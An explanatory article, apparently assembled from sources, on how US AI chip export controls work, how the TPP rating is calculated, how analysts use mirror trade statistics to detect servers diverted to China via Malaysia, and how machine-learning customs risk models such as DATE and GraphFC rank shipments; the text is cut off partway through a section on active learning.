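# Machine learning and data analysis in AI chip export-control enforcement and compute accounting

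## What the chip rules control and what has to be counted

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies build and run large artificial-intelligence models, mainly to keep the chips from China's armed forces and surveillance agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Separate laws in the European Union and some US states place duties on developers who train a model using more than a stated amount of computation.

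Officials need to know where the chips are to apply the export rules, and how much arithmetic went into a model to apply the laws on developers. No instrument measures either directly, so officials, companies and independent researchers work out both from trade statistics, company registers, shipping papers, power readings and published technical details. They do part of this with software, including machine learning (programs that learn patterns from past examples instead of following rules a person wrote).

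The question throughout is which steps software can do, and which need legal powers, human judgement or the consent of another government. Calculating a chip's official speed rating takes one multiplication, and a program can search millions of shipping records for a repeated address faster than a clerk. But software cannot gain entry to a locked server room in Malaysia, and to convict a salesman who knew where the servers were going, a prosecutor needs evidence that a court will accept. Much of the work falls between these cases.

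### Chips, servers and the route to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor that does thousands of multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracks the data-centre GPUs of Nvidia, the largest supplier, from the mid-2000s onwards and names supercomputing and AI among their present uses.

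Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has become the standard against which other AI chips are compared. It contains one logic die (the piece of silicon that calculates) and five stacks of fast memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, explains in a report on possible H200 sales to China that the later H200 pairs the same die with six stacks of a better type. An AI server is a computer with several such chips, commonly eight, linked fast enough to share one job. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to the reference notes of Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, so the eight in a server need up to 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the fans and other electronics. Investigators can therefore use power as a clue, because a building with a small grid connection cannot be running the thousands of chips its owner claims to have installed.

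Nvidia and its rival AMD design chips but don't manufacture them. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes the logic dies; for the most advanced chips this is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. A packaging company (TSMC again, or a specialist) joins the die to its memory. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn mount the finished chips in machines, which they sell to cloud companies or to distributors and resellers. Freight forwarders, which arrange transport and customs papers for other firms' goods, move the machines to the data centre. The operator there may use them itself or rent them by the hour to remote customers.

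Much of this trade never passes through the United States, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software. Every foundry that makes chips of this class currently uses some US technology or software.

Smugglers use the same chain of firms. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Operation Gatekeeper, a case the US Justice Department announced in December 2025. The defendants allegedly had chips delivered to US warehouses, where people replaced the manufacturer's label with an invented brand and declared the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". A search of the export declarations for AI chips would have missed them.

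### FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means FLOP per second, and a TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second. Export rules are based on a chip's speed, while the laws on developers are based on the total number of operations carried out.

Those operations serve two purposes. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. A training run ends, so its developer can add up the operations to get the model's training compute. Inference continues for as long as people use the model. The same chips do both jobs, which makes it harder to infer from someone's hardware what they are using it for.

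BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence chiefly by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula stands in a technical note to entry 3A090 of the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of two. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

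Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* gives the figures needed to calculate the H100's TPP. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic. On 16-bit numbers, each core completes 512 multiply-accumulate steps per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. The chip therefore completes 528 × 512 × 1.83 billion, or about 494.7 trillion, steps per second. Its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830.

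The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. At 8 bits the H100 reaches 1,978.9 TFLOPS, and 1,978.9 × 8 is again about 15,830, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different number format. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which half the values are zero and the chip skips them. As Lockwood points out, the chip does no extra arithmetic when it skips zeros, and BIS counts the undoubled rate.

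The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is 3.3 times that. BIS also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have high performance per square millimetre of silicon, a rule aimed at buyers who would use many small chips instead. The Institute for Progress presumably uses this lower limit when it puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the threshold.

TPP is calculated at the clock speed that the manufacturer declares, so a chip can perform better in practice than its rating suggests. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* describes an example. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, was about 10 percent too fast for the Chinese market, so the company released a slower version, the 4090D, to comply with the rule. Nvidia never fully locked the 4090D's speed, and Chinese owners could run it as fast as the original.

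To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would provide the same computing capacity. By TPP, a chip at the 4,800 limit is worth 0.3 H100e. The conversion hides differences in memory. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same logic die, but the Institute for Progress rates it as clearly better at inference, where chips are often slowed by waiting for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) addresses the same problem by limiting memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, as well as TPP. Estimates in H100e are therefore a fair guide to training capacity but a rougher guide to how many users a stock of chips could serve.

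### The US rules since October 2022

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. A chip then needed a licence for China if it exceeded both of two limits: 4,800 on the processing measure and 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, converts the processing limit into 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits or 150 at 32 bits. Because a chip had to exceed both limits, Nvidia could slow down the links and keep selling otherwise similar chips in China as the A800 and H800.

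In October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping the link speed from the test. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries on its lists of security, missile and arms-embargo concern, apart from close partners. The requirement now also covered companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever they operate, and BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to those companies. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also contains replies to 43 public comments. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version. BIS disagreed but still rewrote the chip entry so that exporters would have less to calculate.

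The most ambitious version of the chip rules was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the outgoing Biden administration released in January 2025. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the framework divided countries into three tiers, with free access or likely approval for the upper two and likely refusal for the third, which included China. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. A less prominent rule released the same week as the framework still requires foundries and packaging companies to check the firms whose chip designs they manufacture.

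For the next year and a half the framework remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and exporters were unsure which of the older rules still applied. BIS guidance in 2026 answered part of that question. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company outside the United States with a Chinese parent, a requirement older than the framework. They could still generally ship H100s to a Malaysian buyer without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent and did not plan to use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

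Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

The current rules date from 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally withdrew most of the 2025 framework and restored the 2023 country lists. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, where goods go to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Recipients with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. In July, BIS had allowed licence-free sales to approved buyers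 in the United Arab Emirates, but exports there now also need licences, except for transactions among pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also extends the controls to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

An exporter therefore has to establish several facts before shipping. The chip's TPP is on a data sheet. The destination is on the customs declaration, which may be false. The buyer's ultimate parent may be listed in a company register or hidden behind several shell companies in different countries. The data centre's operator knows what the chips will be used for, but outsiders mostly do not. Software is good at checking TPP and progressively worse at checking destination, ownership and end use.

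### Two different counts

The abandoned 2025 framework combined both counting problems in one regulation. It covered chips and also the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS removed the model-weight category in November 2026. Training compute now matters mainly under laws that impose duties on AI developers above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act.

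Enforcing export controls means finding physical chips, each with a serial number and a location, and checking whether they are where the buyer said they would be. People who divert chips want to keep them hidden and may forge the records, so a count of diverted chips based on those records will be too low by an unknown amount.

Compute accounting adds up the operations chips perform over time. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds they ran and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. A thousand H100s at full speed for thirty days would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, roughly a quarter of the EU figure. Real runs fall well short of peak speed. The best evidence is the developer's own log. A developer that obeys the law will report the total, but outsiders have to estimate it from what the developer has published.

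The available chips set a loose upper limit on the computation that can be used to train a model. Knowing where the chips are is not enough to determine who used them or for what. For example, one company may own 10,000 chips and use all of them to answer customers' questions, while another owns none and trains a large model on rented ones.

### Who does the work

BIS issues or refuses licences and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Its agents carry out end-use checks, in which they visit sites to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. It can also impose civil penalties. Its resources are small for a worldwide trade, but growing. Miller & Chevalier report a $44 million increase in its enforcement budget for fiscal 2026 and a request for $215 million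 more in 2027, which would more than double the enforcement staff and add specialised engineers.

US Customs and Border Protection handles export declarations and can hold cargo at a port. Its sister agency, Homeland Security Investigations, joins the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on some cases. On its *News and Updates* page, BIS credits Homeland Security Investigations in the $252 million settlement of February 2026 with Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment. The Justice Department brings criminal charges and has to show that a person broke the rules knowingly. Civil and criminal investigations of the same conduct often run at the same time.

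Companies hold much of the information that these agencies lack. Chip makers know their customers and can refuse to sell to them. Server makers and resellers know the next buyer in the supply chain. Cloud providers can see who logs in, from where and for how long. Banks see payments, and a payment from a firm not named in the shipping papers is one of the more common signs of diversion.

Independent research groups such as Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress have no power to demand information, and work from public records and technical data. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and of the world's stock of AI chips. Legislators and journalists often use these groups' figures because governments publish few of their own. The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models and deals with training compute, but it has no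 part in policing US chip exports.

Several of these bodies were at work at once in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips. In November 2026, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported on a joint statement about the case by the Commerce and Justice departments. According to the statement, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June its agents inspected the site with Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement is the departments' own account, and Senator Maria Cantwell has accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings. Commerce requested the sales records, which Nvidia already had, about a year after opening the case.

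## Finding diversion in national trade statistics

Most governments publish trade statistics every month, with separate totals for each product and partner country. Analysts can therefore use them without asking a company for its records, as the Commerce Department had to do with Nvidia's sales records in the Megaspeed case. The totals don't include company names, so an analyst can't identify a smuggler from them, but can find routes where more servers arrive in a country than its data centres seem to need, or where two governments report very different amounts for the same trade.

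### From a declaration to a monthly total

When goods cross a border, the trader or a customs broker files a declaration listing the sender, recipient, country of manufacture and destination, along with the quantity, weight and value of the goods. It also gives an HS code, the international number customs services use to classify the product. Customs officers use the declaration to charge duty and check permits. The national statistics office then removes the names and adds up the values by code, partner country and month. Most traders file electronically, so software does nearly all of this work quickly. For example, the Department of Statistics Malaysia published its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin, December 2025* (2026) on 20 January, less than three weeks after the month ended.

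The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system. Each country then adds its own digits, so two countries' figures can only be compared at the six-digit level.

No six-digit trade code is specific to AI chips. Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its graphics cards under 8473.30, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Code 8471.50 covers processing units for any computer, including a cheap office server, and 8473.30 covers computer parts and accessories, including motherboards and memory modules. Neither code depends on a chip's TPP rating, so the slower RTX 4090D has the same code as the RTX 4090, which it replaced in China.

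Chip trade figures also leave out chips shipped inside other products. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) explains that trade data refer to products as they cross borders. A GPU inside a server is therefore counted under computers, not chips. An analyst who looked only at semiconductor trade would miss most finished AI hardware.

Prices give some help in identifying AI servers in trade statistics. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each, while an ordinary server may cost $5,000. Suppose a country imports 1,000 units under 8471.50 for $50 million, an average of $50,000 each. The imports could be 112 AI servers and 888 ordinary ones, or 1,000 powerful database servers that no export rule covers. A program can calculate average prices for every country and month, but it cannot distinguish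 these two cases without the individual declarations.

All of this assumes that the trader gave the right code. The October servers were in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, on their way from one Asian country to another, and their papers listed them as "electric components", according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The 72 AI servers that officers had seized at the airport in June were declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Customs officials believe that one syndicate was behind both shipments and several other attempts. If such a shipment gets through, the statistics office records it under the wrong product, or leaves it out if it counts as goods in transit.

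### Comparing both sides of the same trade

A server that goes from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export statistics and China's import statistics. Economists call comparing the two "mirror statistics". The method suits AI chips because a false description is more likely on the Malaysian side. The sender is breaking US law and, since Malaysia introduced permits for these chips in 2025, Malaysian law as well. The buyer has generally broken no Chinese law by importing a server, and wants proper customs papers for tax purposes.

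Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made this comparison for Epoch AI in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports:

gap = recorded imports − recorded exports = $3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

That is about $133 million a month, less than half a percent of Malaysia's total exports (roughly $37 billion in December 2025), so nobody would notice it without looking at server exports separately.

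Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, but mirror statistics rarely agree even for legal trade, so each ordinary reason for a mismatch has to be tested separately.

Freight is the easiest explanation to test. Countries usually value exports at the port of departure but include transport and insurance in the value of imports. Statisticians often allow 5 to 10 percent for this difference. Adding 10 percent would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion and leave a gap of $3.14 billion. Shipping would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to close the gap.

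Shipping delays also cannot explain most of the $3.2 billion gap. A server that leaves Malaysia in late December and reaches China in January is counted in different years, but this affects a two-year total only at its start and end. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a delay of a few weeks would shift much less than $3.2 billion, even if the final month were several times busier than average.

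The country of origin is a more serious problem. China's published figures assign an import to the country of manufacture, while an exporting country normally assigns a shipment to its last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and a dealer sells it through Hong Kong to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries' figures then disagree even though every form was filled in correctly. Malaysia builds servers in large numbers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and that Supermicro's new Johor capacity, which began shipping by the end of 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

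An analyst can check this because Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by country of origin as well as destination. Adding the Malaysian-made servers that Hong Kong re-exported to the mainland would show how much of the gap remains. If the gap closed, the figures could be explained without false Malaysian export papers. Diversion would still be possible, because US controls on AI chips also apply to Hong Kong, and a controlled server can take that route with accurate customs papers.

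Statistics offices normally leave goods in transit, such as those that only change planes in a country, out of its trade figures, and they vary in how they treat free trade zones. A Taiwanese server that passes through Kuala Lumpur may therefore be missing from Malaysia's exports. But China should record the server as Taiwanese, so it adds to the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures only if the Chinese importer names Malaysia as the country of origin.

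Customs services may also classify a server without its processors differently, one as a computer and another as a part. Adding code 8473.30, which covers computer parts, to both sides' totals would show how much this matters. Chinese importers sometimes overstate prices to move money abroad despite currency controls, which would inflate the Chinese figure even if no extra servers arrived.

Freight and timing together explain very little of Epoch's gap. Trade through Hong Kong could explain more, but the two headline totals don't show how much. The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport support the smuggling explanation because they confirm that people send AI servers through Malaysia under false descriptions. However, the seizures happened in 2026, after the period Juniewicz studied, and it would take about 260 shipments the size of the October one to make up $3.2 billion.

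Diversion could also exceed the gap, because neither total includes servers that smugglers hide from both customs services or Taiwanese-made servers that Chinese customs correctly record as Taiwanese. Using shipment records, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only about $13.4 million in all.

A program can download the monthly trade figures for every pair of countries, convert the currencies, subtract one country's reported figure from the other's and rank the gaps. Many of the largest gaps would be harmless, because trade through ports such as Hong Kong and Singapore creates gaps in all kinds of goods, so someone who knows the trade has to decide which are worth pursuing. Obtaining the declarations behind a total then requires the cooperation of a customs service, which can also score individual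 shipments for risk.

### From import values to shares of computing power

Customs totals are in dollars, while policymakers mostly want to know how much computing capacity each country has. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database released in October 2026, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production to calculate this capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself.

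To convert trade values into computing power, an analyst has to pick out the AI hardware within each HS code, subtract re-exports, divide by a price to get a number of chips, and express those chips as H100-equivalents. Data on domestic production has to come from other sources because customs records cover only chips that cross a border.

Estimates of chip imports depend heavily on the assumed server price. If a country has net imports of $1 billion and a server with eight H100s costs $400,000, that buys 2,500 servers, or 20,000 H100e. At $200,000 per server, it buys 40,000 H100e. Server values in the two Malaysian seizures differed by about the same ratio, at around RM735,000 each in June and RM1.67 million each in October. Once an analyst has chosen the prices and codes, software can repeat the calculation for every country and month. These choices need regular revision because Nvidia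 releases new models and prices change.

Diversion distorts the result further. If a server enters Malaysia on accurate papers and leaves on false ones, a calculation based on Malaysia's records will still count it there. Using China's import records would correct this for the servers that Chinese customs recorded. The error could be large, since Epoch AI has separately estimated that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. If the 10 percent figure left out all of those chips, China's true share would be nearer 15 percent.

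Analysts accept these problems partly because the alternative, counting data centres one by one, works poorly for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on individual computing clusters and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds, because the data covered only part of China's infrastructure and little public information exists about the rest. The staff also compile a monthly series of world AI-related imports going back to January 2022.

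The share of chips located in a country also differs from the share its companies own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates instead of customs records. By that method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American share of chips by location is almost the same, but largely by coincidence. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia by location and towards Microsoft by ownership.

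In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, used import rankings to defend the November 2026 rule. He pointed out that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest, and concluded that Chinese demand had moved there. The ranking fits that conclusion, but it doesn't distinguish chips that smugglers sent on to China from chips that stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to rent. Renting was generally legal at the time, and ChinaTalk estimates that it supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute.

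### Predicting trade without the controls

Mirror statistics require two countries' reports of the same trade, but another method needs reports from only one. An analyst trains a model on trade from before the controls and uses it to predict what trade would have been without them, which economists call the counterfactual. If actual trade exceeds the prediction, the surplus is a possible sign of diversion.

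One common choice is a random forest, a model made of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into small groups of similar months using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the previous month's imports exceeded $50 million. A tree's prediction for a given month is the average of the group that month falls into, and the forest's prediction is the average over all the trees. People choose the inputs, which might include past trade, economic growth and imports of other electronics, and software does the training and the subtraction.

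The method cannot predict rapid growth in AI chip trade. Each tree predicts an average of values from its training data, so the forest can never predict more than the largest of those values. Taiwan's shipments of Nvidia-type hardware to Malaysia reached $2.74 billion in April 2025, about 35 times the roughly $78 million shipped in April 2023. A forest trained on months no larger than April 2023 would predict at most about $78 million for April 2025. It would report a surplus of at least $2.66 billion even if every server had gone to a legitimate data centre.

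Predicting growth rates or a country's share of world trade avoids this problem and makes it possible to account for worldwide demand. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is about sixfold over two years, and growth was even faster in 2023, so some of Malaysia's 35-fold rise reflects the worldwide increase in purchases of AI hardware.

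A harder problem is that data from before the controls contain almost nothing about the demand that followed, because the controls began in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. No algorithm can supply this information. A useful check is to run the same model on countries that nobody suspects of diversion, or on equipment that the rules do not cover. If these show surpluses of similar size, the model is detecting the AI boom rather than diversion.

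Almost nothing has been published on applying the method to AI chips, and none of it justifies treating a surplus as an estimate of smuggling. Comparing controlled goods with similar uncontrolled goods on the same route is more informative, since a general rise in trade should affect both. HS codes limit this comparison too, because controlled and uncontrolled servers share a code.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

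Taiwan's exports to Malaysia rose so steeply in the spring of 2025 that the increase was obvious without a model. The most widely reported figures came from an X user who had read Taiwan's official data. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* lists shipments of $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. The total for the first four months was $6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024.

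Tom's Hardware had earlier looked at Taiwan's data for March itself and found $1.87 billion, within 5 percent of the X user's number. The increase was 366 percent in its headline and 3,400 percent in the later article. Because the dollar amounts are so close, nearly all of the difference between the percentages must come from the month chosen for comparison.

Taiwan's public database did not show whether these were AI servers, because it listed exports only by the four-digit heading, 8471, which also includes laptops and tablets. But Malaysia is unlikely to have bought well over a billion dollars of extra laptops in one month. Computer parts, the category that includes separate graphics cards, came to only $60.83 million in March. The increase was therefore almost entirely in complete machines, and expensive servers are the only plausible explanation.

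US officials already suspected diversion. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

Malaysia was also building data centres very fast. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* put investment in them at more than $25 billion over eighteen months. That sum would include land, buildings and future spending, but it is large enough to make $6.45 billion of servers plausible. Buyers also had reason to hurry, since the Biden administration's framework would have required licences for Malaysia from mid-May and the US government was considering tariffs on chips. The Johor server factories are a weaker explanation, because factories mostly import parts and the increase was in complete machines.

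Epoch's later comparison puts a rough limit on how much diversion can explain. The $3.2 billion gap covers two full years, yet it is about half of what Malaysia bought from Taiwan in four months. Even if the entire gap were diverted servers from Taiwan, most of the hardware either stayed in Malaysia or left by routes that Chinese customs did not record as Malaysian.

A case from late 2026 shows how normal the first leg of a diversion can look. After a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips was discovered in a Shanghai data centre, Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that had assembled it, checked the serial numbers and found that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said that it had all the required export permits and a signed promise from the customer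 not to resell to restricted destinations. If so, Taiwan's trade statistics for that month correctly recorded an export to Malaysia. Gigabyte could link the rack in Shanghai to that shipment because it keeps serial numbers, which trade statistics leave out. On the day the company announced its findings, Malaysia's trade minister, by then Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to tell his government who its Malaysian customers were.

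## Scoring shipments and companies for risk

The declarations behind the monthly trade totals name the trader, the goods and the route, so a customs service can assess each shipment before releasing it, but it can open only a few. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) gives inspection rates for 90 countries, about 40 percent of which physically check fewer than one transaction in twenty. Customs services therefore rank declarations by risk, and researchers have written programs that learn the ranking from the results of earlier inspections.

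Nearly all of these programs look for importers who underpay duty. AI chip smuggling is much rarer than underpayment, and the offence often happens after the goods have left port with accurate papers.

### From a declaration to an inspection

The software reads each declaration as one row in a table. The Nigerian import records used in *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) have columns for the date, a country, codes for the importer, the customs broker and the office, a ten-digit tariff code, the quantity and weight, the value with and without freight, and the tax due. The software calculates ratios such as value per kilogram and tax as a share of value, and adds each trader's history. Kim and colleagues ranked importers by the share of their past declarations that were found to be fraudulent, and marked the worst tenth as high risk.

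The oldest way to use such a table is to apply a fixed rule, such as inspecting every used car declared below a certain price by a broker with a previous offence. More than 90 countries run their customs on ASYCUDA, a United Nations system in which officers can set simple rules like this. Officers can explain a rule to a trader who objects, but traders can also work out the rule themselves, and someone has to rewrite it whenever the fraud changes.

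A learned risk score instead uses conditions that a program has found in past inspections. The program starts from old declarations, each labeled with whether officers found fraud and how much extra tax they collected. It looks for combinations of column values that separate the declarations where officers found fraud from the rest, then gives every new declaration a score between 0 and 1. Officers open as many of the highest-scoring shipments as they have staff for and record what they find. Those results become labels for the next round of training.

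In the Nigerian records, the model gave a score of 0.98 to a used Toyota worth $16,863 and taxed at less than 0.2 percent of its value. It gave a score of 0.0001 to a $4,673 Toyota taxed at a normal rate.

### Models trained on past inspections

Most of these programs use an ensemble of decision trees. The random forest described earlier averages many independent trees. Customs researchers more often use gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost is the usual software for this. Each path through a tree is a simple rule, such as "heavier than 100 kilograms and more than five items".

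DATE feeds the tree paths into a neural network, which learns a short list of numbers to represent each importer and each tariff code. The network then weights the paths by how much they matter for that importer and those goods, and predicts both the chance of fraud and the extra revenue.

Kim and colleagues used 1.93 million import records from 2013 to 2017, when Nigeria inspected nearly every import, so almost every record was labeled as fraudulent or not. They trained DATE on the earlier years and tested it on 2017, when 2.24 percent of declarations were fraudulent. Of the 1 percent of shipments that DATE ranked highest, 92.7 percent were fraudulent, and these made up 41 percent of all the fraud that year. XGBoost on its own reached 90.0 percent. Choosing the importers with the worst records gave 11.4 percent, and choosing the most valuable shipments gave 2.75 percent, hardly better than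 picking at random. The neural network made more difference to revenue. Inspecting DATE's top 1 percent would have raised 45 percent of the extra tax that inspecting every shipment would have raised, compared with 25 percent for XGBoost's top 1 percent.

A flaw in the data may have made the test easier. Nigeria's system stored both the importer's original figures and the officers' corrected ones for each fraudulent import, but because of a technical fault the researchers received only the corrected ones. The model therefore learned partly from figures that are not available before an inspection. The corrected values and taxes were on average 66 percent above those of a typical shipment, so the researchers multiplied them by 0.6 and ran the test again. Precision, the share of flagged shipments that were fraudulent, stayed at about 93 percent. This only partly resolves the problem, because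 multiplying value and tax by the same number does not change the ratio between them, which is one of the model's inputs.

The World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body that maintains the HS codes, offered DATE to its members in May 2020 through BACUDA (Band of Customs Data Analysts), a project to encourage customs services to analyse their own data. A service could use DATE on its import records to estimate each shipment's risk of undervaluation and the extra revenue to expect from inspecting it. Nigeria planned a trial at two ports that handled about 41 percent of its trade flows. Researchers would first compare the scores with inspections that officers had made without them. Officers would then see the scores before inspecting, and finally the service would cut the number of inspections.

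Graph models also use the connections between declarations. GraphFC treats each declaration as a point and links it to one point for its importer and another for its tariff code, so information can pass between declarations that share either. Linking declarations directly to each other would take far too much memory, because a thousand declarations under one code would need 499,500 links instead of 1,000. GraphFC first learns from all declarations, including uninspected ones, to represent linked ones similarly, and then adjusts itself using the inspected ones.

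Singh and colleagues tested this on import records from three unnamed countries. To imitate an ordinary customs service, they hid the results of 95 percent of the inspections in the training data. The table shows each model's precision on the 1 percent of shipments it ranked highest.

| Country | Fraudulent share of all records | XGBoost | DATE | GraphFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
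| B | 4.1% | 15.1% | 15.2% | 40.1% |
| C | 8.2% | 67.1% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

The graph made a large difference in country B, a modest one in C and none in A. Nearly half of the importers in country B's test period were new, and GraphFC was right 54 percent of the time on declarations from new importers, compared with 7 percent for DATE. The result for new importers is more relevant to chip controls, because a smuggler can register a new company for each order. But DATE did slightly better on new importers in country A, so GraphFC's advantage isn't dependable. The link through the tariff code would also help less with AI servers, which share their code with ordinary servers.

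Accuracy figures can be misleading when offences are rare. Kuo and Chou, in *Manifest Monitoring Model as Support for Customs Risk Management*, trained a neural network on 176,869 Taiwanese import manifests and predicted smuggling in 2019 with an average accuracy of nearly 83 percent. If one shipment in 10,000 contained smuggled goods, a program that labelled every shipment legal would be 99.99 percent accurate without detecting any smuggling.

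### Labels exist only for the boxes that officers open

Nigeria is very unusual in inspecting nearly all shipments. Customs services elsewhere have labels only for the shipments their officers chose to open, so a model trained on those labels learns the officers' past habits along with the signs of fraud.

If a customs service has never opened a consignment declared as "computer components", it has no examples of fraud under that description. The model then gives such consignments low scores, officers keep ignoring them, and the mistake never shows up in the data. In June 2026, Malaysian officers found 72 AI servers declared as "computer components".

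Fraud also changes over time, which researchers call concept drift. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, report that when they tried DATE in live use, drift could ruin its performance. Their remedy is to use most inspections on the highest-scoring shipments and a small part on shipments the model is unsure about. They calculate the uncertainty from the score:

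uncertainty = 1 − 1.8 × |score − 0.5|

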